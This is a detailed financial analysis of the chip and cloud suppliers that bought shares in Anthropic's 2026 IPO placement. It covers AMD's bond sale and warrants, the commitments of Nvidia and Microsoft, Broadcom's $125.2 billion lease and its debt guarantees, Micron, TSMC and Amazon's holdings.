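东方财富网 reports that AMD raised its forecast and now expects total revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027, with data centres providing more than 80 per cent of sales. TNW's *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* cites an analysts' forecast of just over $51 billion in revenue for 2026, so 80 per cent growth would bring AMD's revenue to about $92 billion. AMD's forecast covers all its customers, so Anthropic's contribution is hard to judge. But at $10 billion or more per gigawatt, a long delay at Anthropic would be noticeable.

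### The $4.75 billion bond sale

A few weeks after the July agreement, AMD borrowed $4.75 billion by selling bonds that fall due in three to ten years. It was AMD's largest dollar bond sale ever. Investors were keen, and AMD paid only 0.9 percentage points more than the US government on the ten-year bonds.

The amount was close to the $5 billion AMD had just promised Anthropic, as TNW pointed out. AMD has not connected the two. It said in its filing that the money is for general corporate purposes, which may include repaying debt.

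AMD did not need to borrow to invest in Anthropic. At the end of June it had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments and $3.2 billion of debt. The $2.5 billion it paid in November was less than a fifth of that cash.

AMD had other uses for the money. Bonds worth $875 million were due the month after the sale. By the end of September, AMD held $11.5 billion of inventory, largely to prepare for data-centre orders, and it later agreed to buy two AI companies, Taalas and World Labs. A chipmaker growing this fast has to pay for components long before its customers pay for finished racks, which would be reason enough to borrow on good terms. Because all the money goes into the same accounts, nobody outside AMD can tell which dollars went to Anthropic, and the similar size of the two sums is weak evidence of a link.

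### OpenAI received AMD shares instead

AMD had previously used its own shares to win a large AI customer. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs. AMD expected the partnership to bring in more than $100 billion over the following few years, according to CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*.

As part of that deal, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers 160 million AMD shares, roughly 10 per cent of the company, at one cent each, according to ABI Research. OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all of them. It earns the right in stages, as AMD's share price and the technical delivery of the chips reach targets that AMD blacked out in its public filing.

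AMD's shares opened at $515.21 on 11 November 2026. At that price, 160 million shares would be worth about $82 billion, though OpenAI can collect all of them only if it meets every condition. AMD did not expect to give away nearly that much when it made the offer, because its share price was much lower then.

Anthropic's terms cost AMD far less than the warrant does. AMD pays at most $5 billion and gets Anthropic shares in return, while the warrant brings in almost no cash and dilutes AMD's existing shareholders. That dilution costs them more as AMD's share price rises. Meta also received a warrant for up to 160 million shares, so the two warrants could create up to 320 million new AMD shares. AMD's July announcement mentions no warrant for Anthropic.

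Anthropic agreed to take at most a third as much capacity as OpenAI, which may explain part of the difference. By July 2026, AMD also already had OpenAI and Meta as customers, so it may have had less need to offer its own shares.

The two kinds of deal carry different risks for the customers. OpenAI can sell the AMD shares it earns to pay for chips, but the amount it receives depends on AMD's share price. Anthropic sold a small part of its own equity for a fixed amount of cash and has already received half of the maximum.

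## Nvidia and Microsoft: $11 billion after the promises of November 2025

Nvidia paid $10.0 billion in the placement and Microsoft paid $1.0 billion. About a year earlier, Nvidia had promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. At least part of Nvidia's purchase was probably in addition to its promise, because it seems to have paid some of the promised $10 billion in February. Microsoft's $1.0 billion could be part of the investment it promised or an additional one.

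### The agreement of 18 November 2025

The three companies announced the agreement together. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which would run Claude on Nvidia's chips (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic also agreed to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. Anthropic gave the same figure for its first use of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, so both figures probably refer to the same gigawatt.

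That was a large order even for Nvidia. Three months later, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers had deployed nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell equipment in total.

The announcement was vaguer about the investments than about the cloud purchase. It gave both investments as "up to" amounts, with no minimum, timetable or share price. Nvidia's next quarterly report, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes, added only that its investment was "subject to certain closing conditions".

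Nvidia and Anthropic also began their first engineering collaboration. They planned to tune Claude for Nvidia's current chips and to design future chips with Anthropic's needs in mind. Anthropic already relied heavily on chips from Google and Amazon, so Nvidia was behind them as a supplier. The announcement did not require Anthropic to favour Nvidia, and it said Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner.

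The next day, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended the company's investments in AI developers as a way to ensure its chips power all the leading models. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said, as quoted in Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

### What they had paid before the IPO

The first payments came in Series G, the $30 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on 12 February 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which traces the rounds through Anthropic's announcements, says Series G included "a portion" of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had promised. Anthropic did not say how large the portion was or how the two companies divided it.

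Huang did not say either. On Nvidia's earnings call two weeks later, he listed "a $10 billion investment" in Anthropic among Nvidia's announcements but did not say how much of it Nvidia had paid.

Nvidia's accounts give only a rough idea of how much it paid Anthropic. In the three months to 26 April, which include Series G, Nvidia added a net $17.9 billion to its holdings in private companies. That total covers every private company it invested in, so the payment to Anthropic could have been anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to most of the $10 billion.

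The next round, Series H in May, probably included none of the money that either company had promised. The round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had committed earlier, but this very likely came entirely from Amazon and Google, which would leave nothing from Microsoft. Nvidia mainly sells chips to hyperscalers and does not usually count as one. Either company could still have bought shares in the rest of the round, but AllMind's list shows no further payment by them up to early September.

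A prospectus normally names only shareholders with more than 5 per cent, and Nvidia and Microsoft are almost certainly both below that. If Nvidia had invested its full $10 billion in February at about $25 a share, a rough estimate of the price then, it would have received about 400 million shares. With the 120.5 million from the placement, it would own 3.9 per cent of Anthropic. Microsoft could have reached about 1.6 per cent in the same way.

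The missing February figure matters because shares were much cheaper then. If Nvidia invested $5 billion at $25 a share, it received 200 million shares, which would be most of its stake even though this was the smaller of its two payments. Those shares were worth $16.6 billion at the offering price.

### Why some of Nvidia's money was probably new

Cape Fear Advisors links Nvidia's purchase in the placement to the 2025 agreement, but says this is its own inference. The amounts match, and Nvidia had signed an agreement to invest. But that agreement was for up to $10 billion in total, so if Nvidia paid any of it in February, part of its November payment went beyond the agreement.

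| Paid before the IPO | Left of the 2025 promise | New money in the placement, at least | Nvidia's total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $10 billion | nothing | $10 billion |
| $2 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| $10 billion | nothing | $10 billion | $20 billion |

The third column gives minimums because Nvidia may not have counted any of the purchase towards its old promise. Cape Fear Advisors' inference holds fully only in the first row, which assumes that all the February money came from Microsoft. That is possible because Anthropic described the two companies' money together, but a more natural reading is that both paid something.

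The prospectus wording is also weak evidence of new money. In the passages Cape Fear Advisors quotes, it ties Google's purchase to an option and AMD's to a commitment. For Nvidia's purchase, the newsletter had to rely on a year-old report by Nvidia itself. If Nvidia had been meeting an obligation to Anthropic, the prospectus would have been an obvious place to say so.

Reports from September give a similar impression. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic was in talks to bring in Nvidia as an anchor investor, a large buyer whose early commitment encourages others. One of them said Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026). "Considering" suggests a new decision, although the companies could have been discussing when and how Nvidia would pay what it already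 owed.

If Nvidia was fulfilling its earlier promise, it paid more than three times the February price for shares it might have bought then. If it was investing beyond that promise, it chose to do so at the higher price after seeing nine months of Anthropic's growth.

Nvidia paid less per share than the September talks implied. Anthropic was then hoping for a valuation of about $2 trillion, or roughly $110 a share if that valuation counts every share it might have to issue. Nvidia's $10 billion would have bought about 91 million shares at that price, and it bought nearly a third more at $83.

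### Nvidia's $20 billion of commitments

On 17 November, three days before the placement closed, Nvidia reported $20 billion of equity commitments, meaning investments it had promised but not yet made. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Nvidia's results documents do not make clear whether this total includes its $10 billion payment to Anthropic.

If it does, Nvidia still had $10 billion promised to other companies after the placement. If it does not, Nvidia had promised about $30 billion in total in mid-November and still had $20 billion to pay after the closing.

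The timing makes both versions possible. The quarter Nvidia was reporting ended on 25 October, and Anthropic first named Nvidia as a buyer on 10 November. A figure for that date could therefore leave out a purchase the companies agreed on only in November, but still include anything left of the 2025 promise.

The earlier totals do not settle the question:

| Date | Equity commitments | When Nvidia expected to pay |
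|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | $27 billion | by the end of January 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | $25 billion | $18 billion by the end of January 2027, the rest by January 2030 |
| Reported 17 November 2026 | $20 billion | |

According to Nvidia's quarterly report, the July figure covered "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". A promise to Anthropic, with payment in November, would fit that description and the timetable, but so would promises to several other companies. Even if the $20 billion included the Anthropic purchase, Nvidia could have made that promise in September 2026 rather than November 2025.

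Nvidia's full report for the October quarter was due by 4 December. It covers a period that ended almost four weeks before the purchase, so the payment belongs in the next accounts. Companies also describe important later events in such reports, but Nvidia had to judge whether the purchase was material, as Cape Fear Advisors points out.

Ten billion dollars may not be a large sum for a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It made a net profit of $59.7 billion in the July quarter, or about $10 billion every fifteen days.

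Nvidia's annual report for the year ending 31 January 2027 may indicate whether it already owned a sizeable stake in Anthropic before November. When a private company lists on a stock exchange, Nvidia generally moves its existing shares in that company from one line of its accounts to another, so a large transfer in the final quarter would suggest that it did. But the line combines all such companies, and Nvidia values private shares at the latest price it can observe, so readers would still have to estimate what it originally paid for its Anthropic shares.

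Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in the week that Anthropic named the company as a buyer, according to Revell's *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (2026). Nvidia completed the purchase the following week.

### Microsoft's smaller purchase

All of Microsoft's $1.0 billion purchase could have counted towards the $5 billion limit of its November 2025 promise if it had paid $4 billion or less before the IPO. If it had already paid the full $5 billion, the purchase was entirely new.

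No public information distinguishes these cases. The size of the payment doesn't help either, since Broadcom and Micron paid exactly the same amount. Microsoft's total investment, including the placement, could be between just over $1 billion and about $6 billion.

Microsoft promised to invest "up to" $5 billion, which does not necessarily oblige it to invest the full amount. If it had paid only a small part in February, it might still owe Anthropic several billion dollars, depending on terms that were not in the November 2025 announcement.

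### What Nvidia sells to Anthropic

Anthropic rents most of its Nvidia chips from other companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

The SpaceX contract covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in two groups of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, according to AllMind, which used SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under the contract, which runs until May 2029. That is about $3,800 a month per GPU, which presumably includes electricity, buildings and networking as well as the chip. The rent would total about $45 billion over three years, but the contract allows termination on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

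Nvidia earns its money when SpaceX or Microsoft buys the equipment, not from the rent Anthropic pays to use it. It generally expects payment soon after delivery, although it gives some financially strong customers up to a year. If Anthropic ran short of money in 2028, the cloud provider would lose rent on chips it had already paid for, while Nvidia would lose future orders and its Anthropic shares would probably fall.

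Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent in the July quarter. If its new Anthropic shares became worthless, the investment would have to bring in about $13.3 billion of extra sales at that margin to earn back $10 billion before overheads and tax. If the shares keep their value, Nvidia needs no extra sales to recover its money.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on Anthropic. Nvidia itself can often only estimate who its final customers are, because it sells through server makers and cloud companies. In the management discussion in its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia mentions one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so the company is probably not Anthropic.

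### The Azure contract

Microsoft has a much larger direct claim on Anthropic's spending. Cape Fear Advisors reports that, according to the final prospectus, Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033. That is $17.2 billion more than the original $30 billion commitment. The increase could be larger, because Anthropic may have used and paid for some of the first $30 billion before it calculated the new figure.

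Spread evenly, the Azure minimum comes to about $7 billion a year. Microsoft's purchase in the placement would cover about seven weeks of it. The minimum is well under half of what Anthropic owes Google Cloud over roughly the same period, and about 5 per cent of Anthropic's total compute commitments.

Microsoft has to spend a good deal on Nvidia's systems, and on the power and buildings to run them, before it profits from the contract, while Anthropic pays over several years. Microsoft's margin is not public. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft could rent the same machines to someone else, perhaps for less. Azure is therefore in a safer position than a supplier whose equipment only Anthropic can use, provided that demand for AI computing stays strong.

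### Claude in Microsoft's products

The 2025 agreement made Claude available in Foundry, the service Azure's business customers use to choose AI models and build software with them. The first models offered were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic could then advertise Claude as the only leading model on all three of the largest clouds.

Microsoft also uses Claude in its own products. It promised to keep Claude available in GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers; Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in programs such as Word and Excel; and Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants. Microsoft is Anthropic's customer for these products, so a company that pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot may be using Claude without a contract with Anthropic.

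Neither company has disclosed what Microsoft pays for this use, or how much of it replaces OpenAI's models. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell how much of its Azure bill Anthropic earns back from Microsoft. The arrangement gives Anthropic access to a huge number of office workers it would struggle to reach alone. Microsoft gets a second source of advanced models and can move work between the two suppliers if one becomes better or cheaper.

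### Stakes in Anthropic's rivals

Microsoft has far more money in OpenAI than in Anthropic. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of the company, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. Later funding rounds may have reduced that percentage, but the $1.0 billion Microsoft paid for Anthropic shares in November is still tiny by comparison. Microsoft would probably lose much more if OpenAI collapsed than if Anthropic did.

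Microsoft's investment in Anthropic seems to be part of their supply relationship rather than a move away from OpenAI. If businesses switch from OpenAI's models to Claude, Microsoft's OpenAI stake may lose value, but Microsoft can still rent out Azure's computers and sell Claude to its customers.

Nvidia has invested more widely. In the year to January 2026, it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that buy its chips directly or through cloud providers. Over the next six months, it added a net $31.0 billion to its private holdings. It also backed the French developer Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO*, the sum Nvidia was then considering for Anthropic was larger than that entire round.

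Nvidia's support for OpenAI takes a different form and could cost much more. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data-centre site in Ohio. It would pay only if OpenAI defaulted in certain ways. The guarantees take effect gradually as the site opens, starting in the year to January 2029. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

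Anthropic has not publicly made a comparable promise to Nvidia. Eight months after the partnership began, it agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, and it still uses Google's and Amazon's chips. Nvidia's $10 billion gave it a stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic can still place its next order with another supplier.

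## Broadcom, Micron and TSMC: $2.5 billion from the chip supply chain

Broadcom and Micron each paid $1.0 billion in the placement, and TSMC Partners paid $0.5 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $125.2 billion over five years under a lease with Broadcom, which will accept notes in place of up to $42 billion of that rent. Broadcom has guaranteed much of the debt that other investors are raising to buy chips for Anthropic. Micron makes memory and TSMC makes chips for the companies that supply Anthropic, but neither has a publicly known supply contract with Anthropic itself.

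### From designing chips to leasing them

Broadcom became important to Anthropic through Google's TPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the chip's basic design and the software that runs on it, Broadcom turns that design into a layout that a factory can produce, and TSMC manufactures the chip. Broadcom also supplies other parts, such as the high-speed data connections. Broadcom's agreements with Google to develop and supply TPUs run through 2031, according to Boardroom Alpha's summary of a Broadcom filing.

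Anthropic can rent TPUs from Google Cloud as a finished service. It has also begun leasing chips itself and placing them in data centres that other companies run for it, which it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) shows how heavily the company relies on leases. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier.

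Much of that growth came after an agreement with Google and Broadcom, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 6 April. The agreement covers several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom told its investors that Anthropic would receive about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom. It also cautioned that Anthropic's use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

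### The $125.2 billion lease

The size of the lease became public on 1 October, more than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, described a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity. The final prospectus in November gave the same figure and named Broadcom as the lessor.

Spread evenly, the rent would be about $25 billion a year, or $6.3 billion a quarter, which is more than a third of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue may be much higher by the time the full rent is due, since the new capacity doesn't start to arrive until 2027.

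Broadcom has some protection if Anthropic does not pay. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, much like a tenant's deposit, and it may have to add more. Some defaults would also make a substantial part of the remaining rent due immediately. After two years of even payments, the remaining rent would be about $75 billion.

The chip lease runs for five years, while Global Data Center Hub says some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20, long enough to outlast several generations of chips. The shorter term lets Anthropic move to newer hardware sooner, but it leaves the equipment's owner with five-year-old chips whose future value is unknown.

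### Notes in place of rent

Broadcom promised to lend the money in a note purchase agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, a few days before the companies announced the new capacity. The notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under the lease, and Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash.

Suppose the subsidiary owes Broadcom $1 billion in chip rent for a quarter. Anthropic can issue Broadcom a $1 billion note instead of paying cash. The note settles the rent, and Anthropic then owes Broadcom the $1 billion plus interest, so Broadcom has in effect let Anthropic use the chips on credit.

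Most notes would carry interest of 9 per cent a year. Rijo, who read the published contract, found that the interest is added to the debt every quarter instead of being paid. A $1 billion note would grow by 2.25 per cent to $1.0225 billion after three months, and the next quarter's 2.25 per cent would apply to that larger sum.

The rate is 13 per cent for notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract. The name suggests a time when Anthropic is failing to meet some of its obligations.

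| Time since a $1 billion note was issued | Amount owed at 9 per cent | Amount owed at 13 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.023 billion | $1.033 billion |
| 1 year | $1.093 billion | $1.136 billion |
| 2 years | $1.195 billion | $1.292 billion |
| 3 years | $1.306 billion | $1.468 billion |

After three years at the normal rate, Anthropic would owe about $306 million in interest on the original $1 billion, or $270 million without compounding. The higher rate would add about another $162 million.

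The $42 billion would cover about a third of the rent, or roughly 20 months of even payments. If Anthropic owed all of it at 9 per cent, the debt would grow by about $3.9 billion in a year.

Anthropic told investors that it did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO. It has little reason to issue them soon, because it raised $117 billion in November and, according to Zinner, has roughly $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September. The notes would be more useful later, if the rent grew faster than Anthropic's revenue and other lenders charged more than 9 per cent interest.

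However, they might not be available when Anthropic needs them most. KSL reports that the same defaults that could make the rent due sooner could also limit Anthropic's ability to pay it with notes. Google's remaining $10 billion has a similar weakness because it is tied to revenue targets.

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which could make Broadcom a much larger shareholder than the placement did. Several conversion prices are redacted, but at an assumed price of $83 a share, $42 billion of notes would become about 506 million shares, more than 40 times the 12 million that Broadcom bought in November.

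Broadcom may not end up holding the notes, because it can choose a financing partner to take on some of the lending in return for the interest. If Broadcom keeps the notes, it does not need $42 billion of cash to lend, but it has to wait for rent on equipment that somebody has already paid to build.

The accounts of the final prospectus by Cape Fear Advisors and Zinner do not suggest that Broadcom's share purchase reduced the $42 billion. The purchases by Google and AMD, by contrast, used up part of earlier promises. Zinner's October account of Anthropic's finances did not list Broadcom among the company's equity investors, so the $1.0 billion was probably Broadcom's first investment in Anthropic's shares.

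### The Apollo and Blackstone financing

In May 2026, news outlets reported that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion to buy TPUs for Anthropic. They used a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction. The vehicle borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent.

The deal went ahead, and Apollo (2026) put it at $35 billion in a joint announcement with Broadcom and Blackstone on 9 June. The money was for more than a gigawatt of capacity at sites based on Fluidstack, the cloud company whose rent Google guarantees in Louisiana, with installation starting in mid-2026. Park, writing for the news site Forkast in August, says the deal closed in June, and Cape Fear Advisors' summer account also treats the borrowing as complete.

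The May and June figures almost certainly describe the same transaction. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the planned debt as about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes, for a total of $35.5 billion. Press reports put the equity, which takes the first losses, at about $0.8 billion. That would bring the total to just over $36 billion.

Park puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt that summer at $71 billion, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. The extra $36 billion could be from a later deal that was still being arranged, or from counting the June deal twice.

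Lenders put so much money into fast-ageing chips partly because Broadcom promised to absorb losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to support the debt, but it can take over the lease or sell the equipment to recover some of the cost. For example, if Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $20 billion of guaranteed debt, and Broadcom sold the racks for $8 billion, Broadcom would lose about $12 billion.

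News reports in the spring estimated Broadcom's guarantee at $30 billion to $31 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the actual maximum, $29 billion, in a note on later events in Broadcom's report for the quarter ended 3 May. Anthropic appears there only as "a customer". Broadcom's exposure rises as the racks go into use and falls as Anthropic pays its rent. The $29 billion does not subtract anything Broadcom might recover by reselling the chips.

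Park describes the arrangement as keeping the hardware entirely off Anthropic's balance sheet. The vehicle's borrowing does stay off it, provided accounting rules do not treat the vehicle as part of Anthropic. But Anthropic leases the chips from the vehicle, and once a long lease begins, US rules generally require the tenant to record the rent it owes as a liability.

### Two financings and one lease

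The June deal and the $125.2 billion lease probably cover different equipment. The June vehicle owns its chips and began installing them in 2026. Broadcom is the lessor under the larger lease, which appears to be part of the April agreement for capacity from 2027. If the $125.2 billion covers all 3.5 gigawatts, the rent would be about $36 billion per gigawatt. That is close to what the June vehicle raised for slightly more than one gigawatt, so the lease could plausibly be this large without including the June equipment.

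Another financing fits the lease better. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, four financial companies announced $63 billion for a second special-purpose vehicle. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the deal as part of the capacity agreement Broadcom had announced earlier, with deliveries starting in 2027. This vehicle will also buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

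The simplest reading is that the vehicle will own part of the equipment in the $125.2 billion lease and collect the rent on it. Broadcom would be paid when it sold the equipment, instead of waiting five years for Anthropic to pay. But the companies did not mention the $125.2 billion in their announcement. It is also unclear how the notes would work for this equipment, since they can cover only rent owed to Broadcom and the vehicle would be collecting this rent.

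The lenders' money is split into first-lien and second-lien debt. If the vehicle runs short of money, first-lien lenders have first claim on the equipment, and second-lien lenders get what is left. According to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, the first-lien portion is about $43.5 billion. Blackstone is the only committed second-lien lender.

Broadcom is supporting the equipment's value up to the amount of the first-lien debt. Blackstone's riskier loan ranks behind that debt, so Blackstone depends more on Anthropic's rent and on what the chips would sell for if Anthropic stopped paying.

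| Arrangement | Maximum size | What it pays for | Broadcom's possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes under the lease | $42 billion | Rent that Anthropic owes Broadcom | Notes that Anthropic cannot repay |
| June vehicle | $35 billion | More than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, from mid-2026 | Up to $29 billion |
| October vehicle | $63 billion | Chips and networking equipment, from 2027 | Up to about $43.5 billion |

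### What Broadcom has at stake

The two guarantees together could cost Broadcom up to about $72.5 billion, before it recovered anything from the equipment. Broadcom is unlikely ever to owe that much at once. Anthropic will have paid down some of the debt on the 2026 chips before all the later ones arrive, and even old chips should have some value. The notes could add to the risk, although Anthropic has not issued any and the notes may cover some of the same equipment.

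Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt on 3 May 2026, and made an operating profit of $10.8 billion in the quarter that ended that day. It can easily afford $1.0 billion of shares, but a default by Anthropic could cost it several quarters of profit. In its report for that quarter, Broadcom warned investors that it might take on guarantees, or more risk of customers defaulting, to support its strategy, and might then need to raise money itself.

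Moody's, the credit-rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it did several of these deals in a short time. That concern seems fair, because Broadcom wants its partnership with Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom has not said it will guarantee all of it, but doing so on the June terms would expose the company to several hundred billion dollars of debt.

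Broadcom takes these risks because the sales are large. It expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion the year after. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in the spring that Anthropic would provide $42 billion of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. If that estimate is still about right, Anthropic would account for more than a third of the 2027 total. KSL reports that Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest computing customer that year.

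Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom had to follow Nvidia, which had used its financial strength to support chip sales. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's site in Ohio is an example of this support.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom is both a hardware supplier and a financing partner. Broadcom's decisions about prices and equipment could affect how much computing power Anthropic can get. As a lender, Broadcom might also hesitate to deliver more chips to a customer that already owed it billions. It also has to consider OpenAI, another large AI customer, with which it is working on 10 gigawatts of custom chips.

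The placement gives Broadcom only a weak reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise. A $10 fall in the share price would cost it about $120 million on the shares it bought, while a missed rent payment could cost it far more.

### Micron and the memory beside the chip

Micron's high-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed close to the processor. The short distance and many connections let data move quickly between the memory and the processor.

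Language models need this speed because they are so large, and the processors generally have to read a large part of the model from memory to write each token. If a model needs 1,000 gigabytes of data for each step and its chips' memory can deliver 50,000 gigabytes a second, the chips can complete at most 50 steps a second, even if the processors could calculate much faster. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but it also takes up more memory.

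Micron's only large rivals in this kind of memory are SK Hynix and Samsung, both from South Korea. If one of the three has a production problem, the other two may not have enough spare capacity to make up the shortfall. A chipmaker also has to test a new supplier's memory with its own processor before it can switch.

Using four kinds of chip gives Anthropic limited protection from a memory shortage. If a fault in AMD's design delays its racks, Anthropic can try to rent more TPUs or Nvidia GPUs, but a general shortage of high-bandwidth memory would affect all four.

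Micron normally sells this memory to chipmakers, not to the companies that use the finished chips. An extra shipment to Nvidia could end up in a machine for Anthropic, OpenAI or any other customer. To favour Anthropic, Micron would need some way to reserve memory for equipment already meant for Anthropic, such as the TPUs that Broadcom is supplying under the lease. Broadcom would probably have to be part of that agreement.

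### TSMC and the factories in Taiwan

TSMC Partners made the smallest purchase, but its parent company, TSMC, would be the hardest of the seven suppliers for Anthropic to replace. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including all four families that Anthropic uses.

TSMC, one of the seven buyers, makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD. When Anthropic moves work from Nvidia's chips to AMD's, Nvidia may lose a sale, but TSMC benefits from Anthropic's total spending on computing, so it matters little to TSMC which designer wins the order.

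Using several chip designers does not protect Anthropic from trouble at TSMC. Much of TSMC's most advanced production is in Taiwan, and Anthropic named this concentration as a risk in its prospectus. An earthquake, a blockade or a new trade restriction could interrupt supplies of all four chip families. Few other factories can make chips this advanced, and moving a design to another manufacturer is slow because engineers have to adapt it to different production methods.

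Anthropic may be looking for another supplier. The Information, which published Campbell and Pau's June article *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, has also reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. Samsung competes with TSMC in manufacturing and with Micron in memory, so a deal would give Anthropic another source of both. But the talks are far from producing a working chip, and Anthropic would still need the chips it has already ordered.

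TSMC and Micron also face less risk from Anthropic's debts than Broadcom does. They generally sell to chip designers, which pay for wafers and memory long before Anthropic finishes paying rent on the equipment. If Anthropic defaulted in 2029 on equipment delivered in 2027, TSMC and Micron would normally have been paid already. They would lose future orders and some or all of their investment, while Broadcom could also have to cover the debt on that equipment.

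### No known priority for Anthropic

No public evidence shows that Anthropic sold shares to Micron and TSMC in return for priority as a customer. Cape Fear Advisors and Zinner both worked from the final prospectus, and neither describes a supply contract with Micron or TSMC, a reserved share of production or a promise to serve Anthropic first.

Neither newsletter quotes an explanation from Micron or TSMC for buying the shares. Both most likely bought them because they expected to make money and wanted a closer relationship with a company whose spending increases demand for their products. Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it expects to use it, so its plans could help both companies decide how much production to add, though Anthropic could share those plans without selling them shares.

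Anthropic could have a private agreement, since it does not have to publish every commercial contract. But its prospectus warned investors about the shortage of computing power, so it would have had good reason to tell them if it had secured a large guaranteed supply of scarce memory. On the available evidence, Micron and TSMC bought a small part of Anthropic's future profits, and Anthropic still depends on Broadcom, Nvidia and its other suppliers to secure the memory and factory capacity for its chips.

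## Amazon: the largest supplier shareholder, outside the sale

Amazon bought nothing in the placement, but after the IPO it held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, more than any of the seven buyers. Google, the next largest, held 13.4 per cent. Amazon also holds notes that can convert into about 1.55 billion more shares. Including those, it has a claim to about 3.48 billion shares, eleven times as many as the seven companies bought in the placement.

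Neither company appears to have explained publicly why Amazon stayed out of the sale. Neither Cape Fear Advisors nor *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a reason, though both draw on the final prospectus.

### What Amazon has invested

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic, all through convertible notes, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. It converted some of the notes into non-voting preferred stock in early 2025 and early 2026.

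In April 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. It paid $5 billion immediately and agreed to make up to $20 billion available later. Amazon could invest up to $5 billion of that $20 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds, and it invested the full $5 billion in the May round, Series H.

| When | Amount | What Amazon received |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | $8.0 billion | Convertible notes |
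| April 2026 | $5.0 billion | Preferred stock |
| May 2026 | $5.0 billion | Series H preferred stock |
| **Total paid** | **$18.0 billion** | |
| Still promised | up to $15.0 billion | |

If all its notes convert, Amazon will have paid an average of about $5.17 a share, compared with the $83 the seven buyers paid.

### How $6.2 billion becomes 1.84 billion shares

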